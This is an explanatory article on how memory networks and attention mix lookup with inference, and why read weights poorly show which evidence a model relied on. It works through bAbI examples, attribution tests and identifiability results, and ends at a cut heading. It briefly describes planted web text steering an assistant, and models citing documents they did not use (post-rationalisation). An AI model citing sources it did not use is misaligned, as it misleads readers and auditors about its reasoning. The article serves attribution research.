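# How memory networks and iterative attention mix lookup with inference, and why this makes a model's evidence hard to audit

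## What it means to ask which evidence a model used

A memory network is a neural network that reads from a store of separate entries, such as the sentences of a short story, before it answers a question. It usually reads more than once, and the result of each read changes what it searches for next. Attention in today's language models works on the same principle. Each layer reads from the text so far, and later layers search with terms that earlier layers computed. It is hard to work out afterwards which entries an answer came from, because the model looks things up and draws conclusions in a single calculation.

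A conventional database program keeps lookup and inference separate, which makes its evidence easy to audit. For example, a program that decides whether a shop should give a customer credit might query a database and get back eleven rows of unpaid invoices. Separate code then adds them up and compares the total with a limit. The log of those rows is a full list of the evidence about that customer, since nothing else about the customer can reach the decision. If the decision looks wrong, an auditor can check the rows and then the rule.

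People want the same list from a language model for practical reasons. An assistant may refuse a refund because it read last year's policy, or recommend a supplier because someone planted a sentence on a web page. In both cases somebody has to find the document, correct or remove it, and look for other decisions it affected. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, list detecting planted text as one use of their method for tracing answers. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, describe a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract and wants to know whether it complies with local law and whether its wording came from training documents written for another state. They add that checking a false statement against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it, so it does little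 to help correct the model.

### Soft reads, hard reads and hops

The store consists of *slots*, each holding one entry as vectors, or lists of numbers. The model searches the slots with another vector, the *query*. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) proposes giving each slot a *key*, which the model matches against the query, and a *value*, which the slot returns. For a fact about a film, the key might encode "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". In another of the paper's set-ups, the key is a whole window of text and the value is only the word at its centre, so most of the words that produced the match are not returned.

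A database matches keys exactly. If it holds the value 10 under key 2 and the value 20 under key 5, a search for 5 returns 20 and a search for 4 returns nothing. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a section of an online deep-learning textbook, uses this example to explain why neural networks don't match exactly. Training adjusts a network in small steps, so the output must change smoothly with the query, whereas the output of an exact match changes abruptly. The network therefore scores every key for its closeness to the query and averages the values, giving more weight to those with closer keys. For the query 4, the result is about 19.5, which no record contains, so even a single lookup involves some interpolation.

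The same textbook section works through an example of reading from three slots with the query (1, 1). Each slot's score is the negative of the squared distance between its key and the query. The softmax function then turns the scores into *read weights* by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results, so the weights are never negative and sum to one.

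| Slot | Key | Value | Score | Read weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 | 0.24 |
| C | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | −2 | 0.09 |

The read returns the weighted sum of the values:

0.67 × (1, 3) + 0.24 × (0, 0) + 0.09 × (4, 1) ≈ (1.0, 2.1)

This is the *read vector*, which *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) defines in the same way. Later computation receives nothing else from the read. Slot A matches the query perfectly but gets only two thirds of the weight. Slot B gets almost a quarter, although its value is zero, so it only dilutes the contributions of the other two. This is why the textbook warns that weights show where a layer reads, not what it transmits.

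The read vector also doesn't show which slots contributed to it or by how much. A single slot with the value (1.0, 2.1) and all the weight would have produced the same two numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, one attention head reads vectors of 64 numbers from as many as 1,024 positions. At that size, many different sets of weights give exactly the same read vector, so an auditor can't recover the weights from the vector and has to record them during the read.

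A *soft read* blends all the slots. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), an early design for a network with a separate memory, uses "blurry" operations of this kind that touch every memory location to varying degrees. A *hard read* picks one or a few slots and ignores the rest. In the example, it would return (1, 3) from slot A, and an auditor's list would have one entry. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) describes an image-captioning system with soft and hard versions, and notes that standard methods can train the soft version end to end, whereas the hard version has to sample a location each time.

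According to the survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a weight in hard attention is the probability that a location is the right one to read, while in soft attention it is that location's relative importance in the blend. In practice the difference can be small. For example, multiplying the three scores in the table by ten gives slot A 99.995% of the weight.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that makes repeated soft reads, and calls each read and the query update that follows it a *hop*. In the simplest version, the new query is the old query plus the read vector. Suppose the store holds three sentences, "Mary has the ball", "Mary is in the kitchen" and "John is in the garden", and the question is "Where is the ball?" On the first hop, the word "ball" matches "Mary has the ball", and the read vector adds information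 about Mary to the query. On the second hop, the updated query matches "Mary is in the kitchen".

"Mary" is a *computed key*, a search term that was not in the question and that the model had to work out. The step from the ball to Mary is therefore both lookup and reasoning, and unlike the database and the credit rule, the two cannot be separated at any point in the calculation. If the first read mistakenly blends in a little of "John", the second search is partly a search for John.

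### Available, read and relied on

Someone who asks whether the model used the sentence "Mary is in the kitchen" could be asking whether the sentence was available, whether the model read it, or whether the answer relied on it. These questions can have different answers even in a three-sentence story.

The sentence about John was available, but the model may not have read it. Reading is a matter of degree, because a soft read gives every slot some positive weight, so whoever keeps the log must choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero. Sometimes only part of the store is available. To save computation, Miller and colleagues first select the slots whose keys share at least one word with the question, ignoring very common words, and they do not repeat the selection on later hops. In this story, that filter would discard "Mary is in the kitchen" before the first read, because it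 and "Where is the ball?" share only very common words.

A model can also read a sentence without relying on it. *Reliance* means causal dependence, so a model relies on a piece of evidence if its answer would have been different had that evidence been different. Suppose the ball ended up in the kitchen in nearly all the stories a model saw in training. The model might put most of its second read on "Mary is in the kitchen" and answer "kitchen", and still answer "kitchen" after someone changes the sentence to "Mary is in the office". Its read weights would look the same as those of a model that had followed the story.

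A log of a model's run can record which evidence was available and which evidence the model read. Whether the model relied on that evidence depends on what would have happened in a different run, so no log of the original run, however detailed, can settle it alone. An auditor has to carry out the other run or find a trustworthy substitute for it.

Duplicates also complicate the definition. If the story contains "Mary is in the kitchen" twice, changing either copy alone may leave the answer the same, even though the answer may depend entirely on the two together. A claim about reliance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pieces of evidence change, and to what.

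The kitchen habit in this example is a case of *parametric knowledge*, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights without any supplied text. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), calls it implicit memory and contrasts it with explicit memory, the documents and databases that a model can query. The credit program would have something similar if it had memorised some of the customers. A large language model has parametric knowledge of a vast number of facts, and a log of retrieved documents does not show when it uses them.

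### Support and contribution

Most systems that show their sources do so with citations. A citation encourages readers to believe both that the cited passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026, *Cited but Unused*).

Worledge and colleagues supplied the usual names for this distinction. *Corroborative* attribution finds sources that agree with a claim. The test may be an exact match of words, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, where the claim follows logically from the source. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. *Contributive* attribution finds sources that made a difference to what a particular model wrote. Worledge and colleagues formally define it only for training documents, by comparing the model with one trained without a given document.

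They illustrate one version of the comparison with the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. In this sense, a document contributed to the answer if a model trained without it would say "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would say "3,475,000 metres", which has the same content. In an appendix they extend the idea to text in the prompt, comparing the answer with the one the model would give without that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built their method on this second comparison, which is the relevant one for a model that reads from a memory.

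A source can contribute to a model's statement without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the case of a model that misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. No source supports the false statement, so an investigator has to search for what contributed to it in order to find the misread fact.

Conversely, a source can support an answer without contributing to it, which is harder to notice because the output looks normal. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) discuss this case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany. It answers "Berlin" from parametric knowledge, finds a retrieved document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and cites it. They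 call this *post-rationalisation*. The citation is *correct* because the document supports the claim, but it is not *faithful*, because that would also require the document to have causally influenced the claim. A model that had taken the answer from the document would have produced the same sentence and citation, so a reader cannot distinguish the two cases from the output.

When a model cites a document it didn't use, it does little harm to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital, because the reader can check the document. The harm is greater when the retrieved documents disagree. A model that answers from memory and then cites whichever document agrees with its answer appears to have weighed the evidence, but correcting the cited document later will not change the answer.

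### Kinds of test

A *deletion test* removes a source and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. For a source *s*, the usual measure is

log p(answer | question, all sources) − log p(answer | question, all sources except *s*)

and a large drop counts as evidence that *s* contributed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out a weakness, with an example from software documentation. A passage correctly explains that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a data-analysis library. The model may have learned this in training already. Removing the passage then changes little, and its score comes out near zero, as an irrelevant passage's would. They therefore separate whether a passage is *necessary* (the model gets the answer wrong without it) from whether it is *sufficient* (the model gets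 the answer right with only that passage, or a small set containing it). With two copies of the same fact, each copy can be sufficient and neither necessary.

*Counterfactual substitution* replaces a fact in the evidence with a false one and checks whether the answer changes to match. Abbas and colleagues replace the fact in every retrieved passage, including titles, so that no duplicate of the original remains. They argue for substitution over deletion because deletion removes support from all the candidate answers at once and does not force a choice between them. The two tests can disagree about the same passage because a model may use parametric knowledge when the passage is missing but follow the passage when it contradicts that knowledge. They acknowledge that substitution can also fail, since a model might use the genuine passage but not follow a false version of it, and the test would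 then wrongly attribute the answer to memory.

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the story with Mary in the kitchen and the same story with Mary in the office. The researcher then copies an internal vector from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes.

All these tests take extra runs of the model, so researchers also look for signals that take less computation and might predict the result, such as a read weight or the model's confidence. They often score such a signal by its *AUROC*, the probability that it correctly ranks an answer that came from the documents against one that came from memory. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Researchers must first label each answer by its source. If the labels come from a substitution test, a high AUROC means that the signal agrees with that test, including where the test is wrong.

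## The end-to-end memory network: repeated soft lookups as reasoning

Memory networks are small enough to work through by hand, so they are a good place to start looking for the evidence behind a model's answer. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) introduced them as an alternative to recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and compress it into one vector of limited size. Recurrent networks are bad at remembering particular facts from far back in the text. A memory network avoids this by storing each sentence in its own slot.

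The design has four components: *input* converts text into the network's internal form, *generalisation* updates the memory, *output* reads from the memory, and *response* turns the result into words. Generalisation is so named because it could in principle compress or revise old entries. In the version that Weston and colleagues built, it only writes each new sentence into the next empty slot, so the memory is a transcript of the story and all the reasoning happens in output and response.

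### Hard reads trained on labelled evidence

In their example story, Joe and Fred both go to the kitchen, where Joe picks up some milk. He carries it to the office, puts it down and goes to the bathroom. The memory holds one short sentence for each of these six events, and the question is "Where is the milk now?"

The output component makes hard reads. It scores every sentence against the question and takes the highest-scoring one, "Joe left the milk". It then scores every sentence against the question and that sentence together, and takes "Joe travelled to the office". The response component scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and these two sentences, and answers "office". Joe went to the bathroom after he left the milk, so the network needs information about the order of events to avoid answering "bathroom". Weston and colleagues therefore added features that show which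 of two sentences is older.

This is close to the database log. The response component receives the question and two sentences, and the log of the reads records both. In the basic version without the time features, each sentence's score depends only on that sentence and the query, so the log also shows which sentences could be deleted without changing the selection: those that were not selected. Rewriting one of those sentences can still change the answer, because the new wording might score highest.

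Hard reads are difficult to train because a wrong answer doesn't show how to adjust them. Weston and colleagues avoided this problem by training with labelled *supporting facts*, the sentences needed to answer each question. Training raises the labelled sentence's score until it exceeds every other sentence's score by a fixed margin, separately for each of the two reads. The network sees no labels at test time. But it was trained to match them, so a log that matches the labels on new stories is not independent evidence of how the network would have reasoned without that training.

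The network was tested on stories from a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest setting, a network with two reads answered 99.9% of questions correctly, compared with 44.4% for one with a single read and 29.0% for an LSTM, a recurrent network with an improved memory. Some of the sentences needed to answer the questions were as many as 65 sentences back.

### Soft reads learned from answers alone

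Such labels are easy to get from a simulation but rare elsewhere. In slides about their model, Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe labelled reads as feasible only for simple tasks. Their end-to-end memory network replaces each hard read with a soft one, and learns what to read using only the stories, questions and answers.

Each sentence *i* gets a key mᵢ and a value cᵢ. In the simplest version, the key is the sum of learned vectors for the sentence's words, and the value is a similar sum that uses a different set of word vectors. A further set turns the question into the first query, *u*. One read then consists of

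pᵢ = Softmax(u · mᵢ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ

where pᵢ is the read weight on sentence *i* and *o* is the read vector. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The update between hops is

u(k+1) = u(k) + o(k)

The number in brackets counts the hops. After the last hop, K, the network compares the final query with one vector for each possible answer, stored as the rows of a matrix W:

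answer probabilities = Softmax(W u(K+1))

Most of the experiments use three hops. A plain sum of word vectors ignores word order, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues weight each word by its position in the sentence. They also add a learned vector for how many sentences ago each sentence occurred, which lets the network tell whether someone dropped an object before or after taking it.

Because the reads are soft, training can use the error in the answer to adjust all the word vectors, including those that determine what the network reads. But some training runs failed badly depending on their random starting values, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each model ten times and kept the one with the lowest training error. Starting training without the softmax in the hops also helped. The network at first multiplied each value by its raw score, and on one task this change cut the error from over 50%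 to 1.6%.

An external memory keeps storage separate from computation, since reading a sentence does not alter its slot, but the search still mixes the two because the query contains everything the network has worked out so far. The slides don't make this distinction when they describe external memory as "separating memory from computation", in contrast to recurrent networks, which mix them.

### The milk story

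Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their network on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). Software moves characters and objects around a small world, as in an old text adventure game, and writes the story as it goes. It tracks where everything is, so it can also produce the right answer and the supporting facts for each question. The milk in these stories could be in any room, so the network can't learn the answer in training the way a large language model learns the capital of Germany.

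In one of the published examples, the question is "Where is the milk?" and the network correctly answers "hallway". These are its read weights:

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John dropped the milk. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| John took the milk there. | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.00 | yes |
| Sandra went back to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |
| John moved to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
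| Mary went back to the bedroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | no |

The network was trained without the supporting-fact labels, yet it put nearly all its weight on the two labelled sentences in a sensible order, first the one about who had the milk and then the one about where that person went.

Even this record is incomplete. The weights printed for hop 1 add up to 0.94 instead of 1, and rounding can explain at most 0.025 of the gap. The remaining weight must have gone to slots that the table leaves out, which might hold earlier sentences or the blank padding that brings every story to the same length. In another example from the same figure, where the question is whether a suitcase fits in a chocolate, the five weights printed for hop 1 add up to only 0.21, so almost four fifths of the weight is missing from the table.

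The more serious omission is "John", the computed key in this story. The question doesn't mention him, so the network had to find him before it could search for "John moved to the hallway". The weights show only that the network read one sentence and later another. A person looking at the table infers the link because both sentences contain his name. A network that had learned to look for somebody moving two sentences after the milk changed hands could produce the same weights. To distinguish the two possibilities, an auditor could change the second sentence to "Mary took the milk there" and see whether the third read moves to "Mary went back to the bedroom".

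The equations do give some reason to think that the name matters. By default, Sukhbaatar and colleagues use *adjacent* weight tying, in which the values at one hop serve as the keys at the next. When hop 2 reads "John took the milk there", it adds John's word vector to the query in the same form that the hop 3 keys use. In the score for "John moved to the hallway", the match between the two Johns is the dot product of a vector with itself, which can't be negative. The position weights don't change this, because they are never negative either. The name adds no such term to the score for "Mary went back to the bedroom".

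The tying probably also explains why the network read the same sentence twice. After hop 1, the query contains 0.88 times the sentence's value, which is also its key for hop 2. Matching a vector with itself gives a high score, so the network tends to return to the sentence it has just read, although at hop 3 it moved on despite this effect. Neither of these two calculations is in the paper, but both follow from its equations.

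### Direct and indirect contributions

An auditor might hope to do better than read weights by working out how much each sentence added to the answer. With adjacent tying, this network allows an exact calculation. The paper doesn't include it, but it takes only two steps. The final query is the question's vector plus the read vectors from all the hops, because each hop only adds to the query. Each read vector is in turn a weighted sum of the sentences' values. For a possible answer with the vector *w*, it follows that

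score = w · u(1) + Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(k) × (w · cᵢ(k))

The score is exactly the sum of one term for the question and one term for each sentence at each hop. The five printed sentences and three hops give 16 terms, but only five have weights that don't round to zero: the question's term, "John dropped the milk" and "John took the milk there" at hop 1, "John took the milk there" at hop 2, and "John moved to the hallway" at hop 3. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the query by a learned matrix at every hop. Its score still splits into separate terms, but the terms from earlier hops pass through the matrix.

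This breakdown is a misleading account of the evidence, even though its terms add up exactly to the score. The two terms for "John took the milk there" in the score for "hallway" would have been the same if John had moved to the garden instead and the first two reads had not changed. The sentence contains no information about the hallway, and its terms give no reason to prefer "hallway" to "garden" or "bedroom". An auditor who ranked the sentences by these terms could easily conclude that only "John moved to the hallway" mattered.

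But "John took the milk there" mattered mainly because it steered the third read toward sentences about John, and the sum leaves this out because it treats the read weights as given. A sentence's *direct* contribution is what it adds to the answer scores while the weights stay fixed. Its *indirect* contribution is its effect on later queries, and through them on the weights of later reads. If the sentence had named Mary and the third read had shifted to sentences about her, the largest change in the sum would have been in another sentence's term.

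Adding up the weights over the hops doesn't solve the problem. "John took the milk there" would total 1.88 and "John moved to the hallway" 1.00. This gives the milk sentence credit, but only because the network read it twice. A network that found John in one read and the hallway in the next would do the same reasoning and give a different ranking.

Deletion is also harder to interpret than it was with hard reads. If someone removes "John took the milk there", the weights of the other sentences must grow to sum to one. At hop 1 they totaled 0.12, and half of that was on "John dropped the milk". If the other scores stay the same, its weight rises from 0.06 to about 0.5. The deletion test then measures the effect of putting more weight on the remaining sentences as well as the effect of losing the deleted one.

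In a network this small, an auditor can trace part of the indirect route by hand. The logarithm of the ratio between two read weights equals the difference between their scores, and the query at hop 3 is the sum of the question and the earlier reads. So the log ratio between the hop 3 weights on "John moved to the hallway" and "Mary went back to the bedroom" also splits exactly into terms, including one from reading "John took the milk there" at hop 2. The auditor needs the keys and values as well as the weights, and has to repeat the calculation for each earlier read, whose weights depend on the reads before it.

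Large language models have many sets of read weights in every layer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging these weights has proved an unreliable guide to a token's influence, and instead use deletion tests to learn how much each set should count. Other researchers have directly tested whether a memory network's weights show what its answer relied on.

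### Different weights, same read vector

Two reads with very different weights can return the same vector, even when the keys are the same. Suppose a memory has four slots, and each key and value has two numbers. The query (1.95, 0) gives the weights in the column "Read X", and the query (−1.95, 0) gives those in "Read Y".

| Slot | Key | Value | Read X | Read Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.01 |
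| B | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| D | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Both reads return (0.5, 0.5), although read X took almost everything from A and D, and read Y from B and C.

In general, different sets of weights can produce the same read vector. Sukhbaatar and colleagues limit the memory to the 50 most recent sentences and use vectors of 20 numbers when they train a model on a single task. A change in the 50 weights leaves the read vector the same if it satisfies 20 equations, one for each number in the vector. The weights must also still sum to one, which adds a 21st equation. With 50 unknowns and 21 equations, the weights can change in at least 29 independent directions without affecting the read vector. The softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions won't make a weight negative.

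This count is not in the paper either. It guarantees nothing for the models that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on all 20 tasks together, which have vectors of 50 numbers, or for a story of five sentences like the one about the milk.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues had reached the same result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They call attention weights *identifiable* if an attention head's output determines them uniquely. For a text of *n* tokens and values of *d* numbers, they prove that the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. With 50 slots and 20 numbers, that is 29 directions. In BERT, the language model they studied, *d* is 64, so the problem appears in texts of more than 65 tokens. For the GPT-2 head that reads from 1,024 positions, the formula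 gives at least 959 directions.

They also explain why the freedom can be small in practice. A weight close to zero can hardly fall further, which rules out large changes in many directions. At hop 3 of the milk story, almost all the weight is on one sentence, so a very different set of weights could give the same read vector only if other sentences' values happened to combine into something close to that sentence's value.

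Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues did not consider how a head produces its weights. A different set of weights is a real alternative only if the head could have produced it by matching queries with keys, and the size of the keys limits which sets it can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues claimed, though still not always unique.

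The objection is stronger for a trained memory network with a given story, because the keys are then fixed and only the query can vary. With vectors of 20 numbers, there are 20 unknowns and 20 equations, so an alternative may not exist. The four-slot example meets the objection, because two queries produce the two reads from the same keys, but its keys were chosen to make that happen.

The weights also matter when two sets of them give the same read vector. Suppose someone corrects slot A's value from (0, 0) to (1, 0). With the weights of read X, the read vector moves to (0.99, 0.5), but with those of read Y, it barely moves. The two reads returned the same vector before the correction but depend on different slots, and an auditor wants to know which slots a read depends on.

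For this reason, the *effective attention* that Brunner and colleagues propose as a remedy is of limited use for an audit. It removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It can show, for example, that the large weight BERT's middle layers put on the marker between two pieces of text makes no difference to what those layers compute. In the four-slot example, however, effective attention is the same for both reads: 0 for slot A, 0.17 for B and C, and 0.33 for D. It depends only on the values and the read vector, so it can't show which entries the network read.

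### What extra hops add

If later reads build on earlier ones, removing hops should raise error rates most on questions that need a chain of facts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hops on all the bAbI tasks together, with 1,000 training examples per task. The last column of the table gives the error rates of an improved version of the 2014 memory network, which makes hard reads and learns from supporting-fact labels.

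| Error (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | Hard reads with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 tasks | 25.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| One supporting fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Two supporting facts | 62.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Three supporting facts | 76.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 0.0 |
| Basic induction | 47.4 | 51.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Path finding | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 64.0 |

One hop is enough when a single sentence contains the answer. When the answer depends on two supporting facts, as in the milk story, a second hop cuts the error by three quarters and a third hop helps little.

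The clearest case is basic induction. In the published example, the question is what colour Greg is, and the story says that Greg is a frog, that Brian is a frog and that Brian is yellow. The three-hop network reads these sentences in that order, with weights of 0.76, 0.98 and 1.00, and answers "yellow". A two-hop network can't complete the chain, and its error is around 50%. With ten times as much training data, its error is still 46.4%, while the three-hop network's falls to 0.4%. This is better evidence of chained lookup than the weights alone, because it shows how changing the network affects its answers.

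The number of hops doesn't always match the number of facts, though. On questions with three supporting facts, the third hop brings no improvement. The one-hop network still gets 38% of the two-fact questions right, although it can't use the name it finds to search again. Random guessing would get about 17%, since the stories typically have six locations. A correct answer to a two-fact question is therefore weak evidence that a network connected the two facts.

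The labels clearly help. The best jointly trained network without them has a mean error of 12.4%, compared with 6.7% for the network with them. The network with labels also uses short word sequences, has additional non-linear layers and can vary the number of reads, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But hard reads do badly without labels. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the labels with a rule that each sentence read should share a word with the one before, the mean error of the hard-read network rose to 40.2%. Later researchers returned to supporting-fact labels to make models select their evidence before answering.

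These results come from very simple stories with a vocabulary of fewer than 200 words. One reviewer objected that the paper shouldn't claim to handle more realistic question answering based on bAbI, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues agreed to tone the claim down. Researchers still use the tasks, though. A benchmark called BABILong places the same short stories inside long passages from books, so a model must find the facts before it can connect them. *Q-RAG* (2025) reports that most models do worst on the questions with three supporting facts, and according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), even frontier language models have not saturated that task.

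The memory networks fail at path finding for a different reason. In a typical story, the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of it, and the question is how to get from the den to the kitchen. The answer is west, then north. Weston and colleagues, in their paper on the tasks, call this a search problem. The network has to find both sentences and reverse one of them, since the den is east of the hallway but the route from the den to the hallway goes west. Even with labels marking which sentences to read, the error is 64%. A perfect list of the evidence would not explain these mistakes, because they can happen after the network has found the right sentences.

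With 10,000 training examples per task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced the error on path finding to 2.3%, from 66.5% for a similar network. They used larger vectors and, after each hop, passed the query through a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. With the ReLU, the answer score can no longer be divided exactly into one term per sentence, because whether a number in the query is set to zero depends on everything added to it so far. What one sentence adds to the score therefore depends on the others.

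## Whether a memory network's attention shows what it relied on

People usually inspect a memory network by printing its read weights for each hop and checking whether they fall on sensible entries. In 2018, researchers who had built more powerful memory networks did this and treated the weights as a record of the model's reasoning. Others soon tested whether the answers depended on the entries with the most weight, and their results became part of a wider, still unsettled dispute about attention.

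### Weights as a record of reasoning

Pavez, Allende and Allende-Cid (2018) state the optimistic view most plainly in *Working Memory Networks*, where they say that the attention weights for each hop show which memories the model treated as relevant to its answer. Their model makes four hops, keeps all four read vectors, and passes them in pairs to another network that computes the answer. With 10,000 training examples per task, it got 0.4% of the bAbI answers wrong.

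One of their examples is a basic induction question about the colour of Greg, which the model correctly answers with "white":

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Supporting fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian is white. | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.89 | no |
| Bernhard is white. | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.81 | no |
| Julius is a frog. | 0.16 | 2.03 | 0.39 | 0.26 | yes |
| Julius is white. | 0.09 | 0.23 | 2.42 | 1.32 | yes |
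| Greg is a frog. | 1.95 | 1.60 | 0.77 | 0.25 | yes |

Some numbers exceed one because the table sums the read weights of the model's eight attention heads. Over the first three hops, the largest number moves from "Greg is a frog" to "Julius is a frog" to "Julius is white", the order in which a person would use these facts.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The eight heads have a total weight of 8 at each hop, and the five printed sentences never account for more than 4.35 of it, so between 46% and 66% of the weight is on slots that the table leaves out. All three colours in the printed sentences are white, so a model that ignored the frogs and answered with the most common colour would also be right. The fourth hop is consistent with this, since it spreads its weight over all three white animals. Changing "Julius is white" to "Julius is green" would help show which method the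 model uses. The weights also show only what reaches the last network, which does the rest of the reasoning. Pavez and colleagues use a relation network for this step, and they say that relation networks do not offer this kind of insight.

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, make a stronger claim for MAC, a model that answers questions about pictures of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders. At each step, MAC weights the words of the question and then the regions of the picture. In one example, its attention goes to a green ball, then to a red cylinder to the left of the ball, and then to a yellow cylinder. It passes over the other red rubber objects in the picture. Hudson and Manning call this "strong evidence of the ability of the model to perform transitive reasoning".

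MAC's design offers another argument for trusting the weights. The question can influence what the model takes from the picture only through attention weights and gates, because the model never mixes the vectors for words with those for regions. A search that used a computed key would therefore have to show up in the weights. But the final classifier also receives the question directly, so the question can affect the answer without going through the weights. A baseline given only the type of question gets 42% of the answers right. MAC gets 98.9%, so it must use the picture for most questions. This doesn't establish that it used the regions with the most weight, because convolutional layers combine each region with its surroundings before MAC applies attention.

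### Flat weights on medical case reports

Before writing *Why can't memory networks read effectively?* (2019), Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans planned to extend a memory network with medical knowledge, partly because they found the design transparent. They abandoned the plan when the basic network turned out to be bad at reading.

The task was to fill a gap in a sentence with a medical problem, test or treatment from a clinical case report. The memory had up to 300 slots, each holding a possible answer and the two words on either side of it. The network made one soft read and then chose from about 567,000 possible answers. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and has a maximum of 100.

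| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory network | 16.8 |
| QueryClassifier, which sees only the question | 15.1 |
| Most frequent medical term in the report | 19.0 |
| Memory network that answers from its top-weighted slot | 34.7 |

The first two rows suggest that the network hardly relied on the report. It scored only 1.7 points higher than a classifier that saw no evidence. On questions whose answers had also been answers in training, the gap was 3.6 points. But these rows compare separately trained models, and two models with similar scores can get different questions right. To find out whether a particular answer relied on the report, someone would have to give the same network a different report.

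The read weights help explain the poor score. In a version of the network that replaced medical terms with numbered symbols, the largest weight in a read averaged 0.016, so the read vector was close to a plain average of everything in memory. Replacing the value in the slot with the largest weight would move the read vector by less than 2% of the difference between the old and new values.

The network may have found some slots much more relevant than others, even though all its weights were small. It computed the weights by applying the softmax to cosine similarities, which always lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight could be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. In a full memory of 300 slots, even a perfect match could get a weight of at most 0.024, and only if every other slot were as different from the question as possible. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows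 from the equation for the weights. A weight of 0.016 may therefore show a strong preference in this network, whereas in the milk story it would be negligible. An auditor who used the same threshold for both would find no evidence behind the medical answers.

The order of the weights was much more informative than their size. When Šuster and colleagues removed the output layer and took the answer from the top-weighted slot, the score doubled to 34.7. Some of the gain has nothing to do with attention, because about 60% of the correct answers in the development data had never been answers in training. That is a problem for a network that chooses from a fixed list, but not for one that points to a place in the report.

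A further series of experiments largely removes this complication. The numbered symbols cut the list of possible answers to 443, almost all of which occurred in training. This change alone raised the score only to 18.1. Adding a marker for the answer in the top-weighted slot raised it to 33.9, and starting from pretrained word vectors raised it to 36.7. Šuster and colleagues then removed the read vector, so that the output layer received only the marker. The score rose to 38.7, so the blend of slots in the read vector had apparently been lowering it.

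In the original network, then, the right passage could get the most weight while the answer barely depended on it. A clinician might find the correct treatment in the top-weighted slot and assume that the network had used it. The version with only the marker is easier to audit because it in effect makes a hard read, so a change elsewhere in the report affects the answer only if it changes which slot comes first. That version still doesn't perform well, given that a baseline with no memory network, which picks the term whose surroundings are most similar to the question, scores 43.7.

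On the Children's Book Test, in which a model fills a gap in a story from ten options, the same network got 67.5% of the missing verbs and 63.2% of the missing prepositions right. The question-only classifier did about as well, with 67.2% and 63.5%. The story added 1.4 points for names and 2.9 for common nouns. Printing the read weights would have shown passages from the story for every answer, including those the network could have given without the story.

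### A shortcut in false-belief stories

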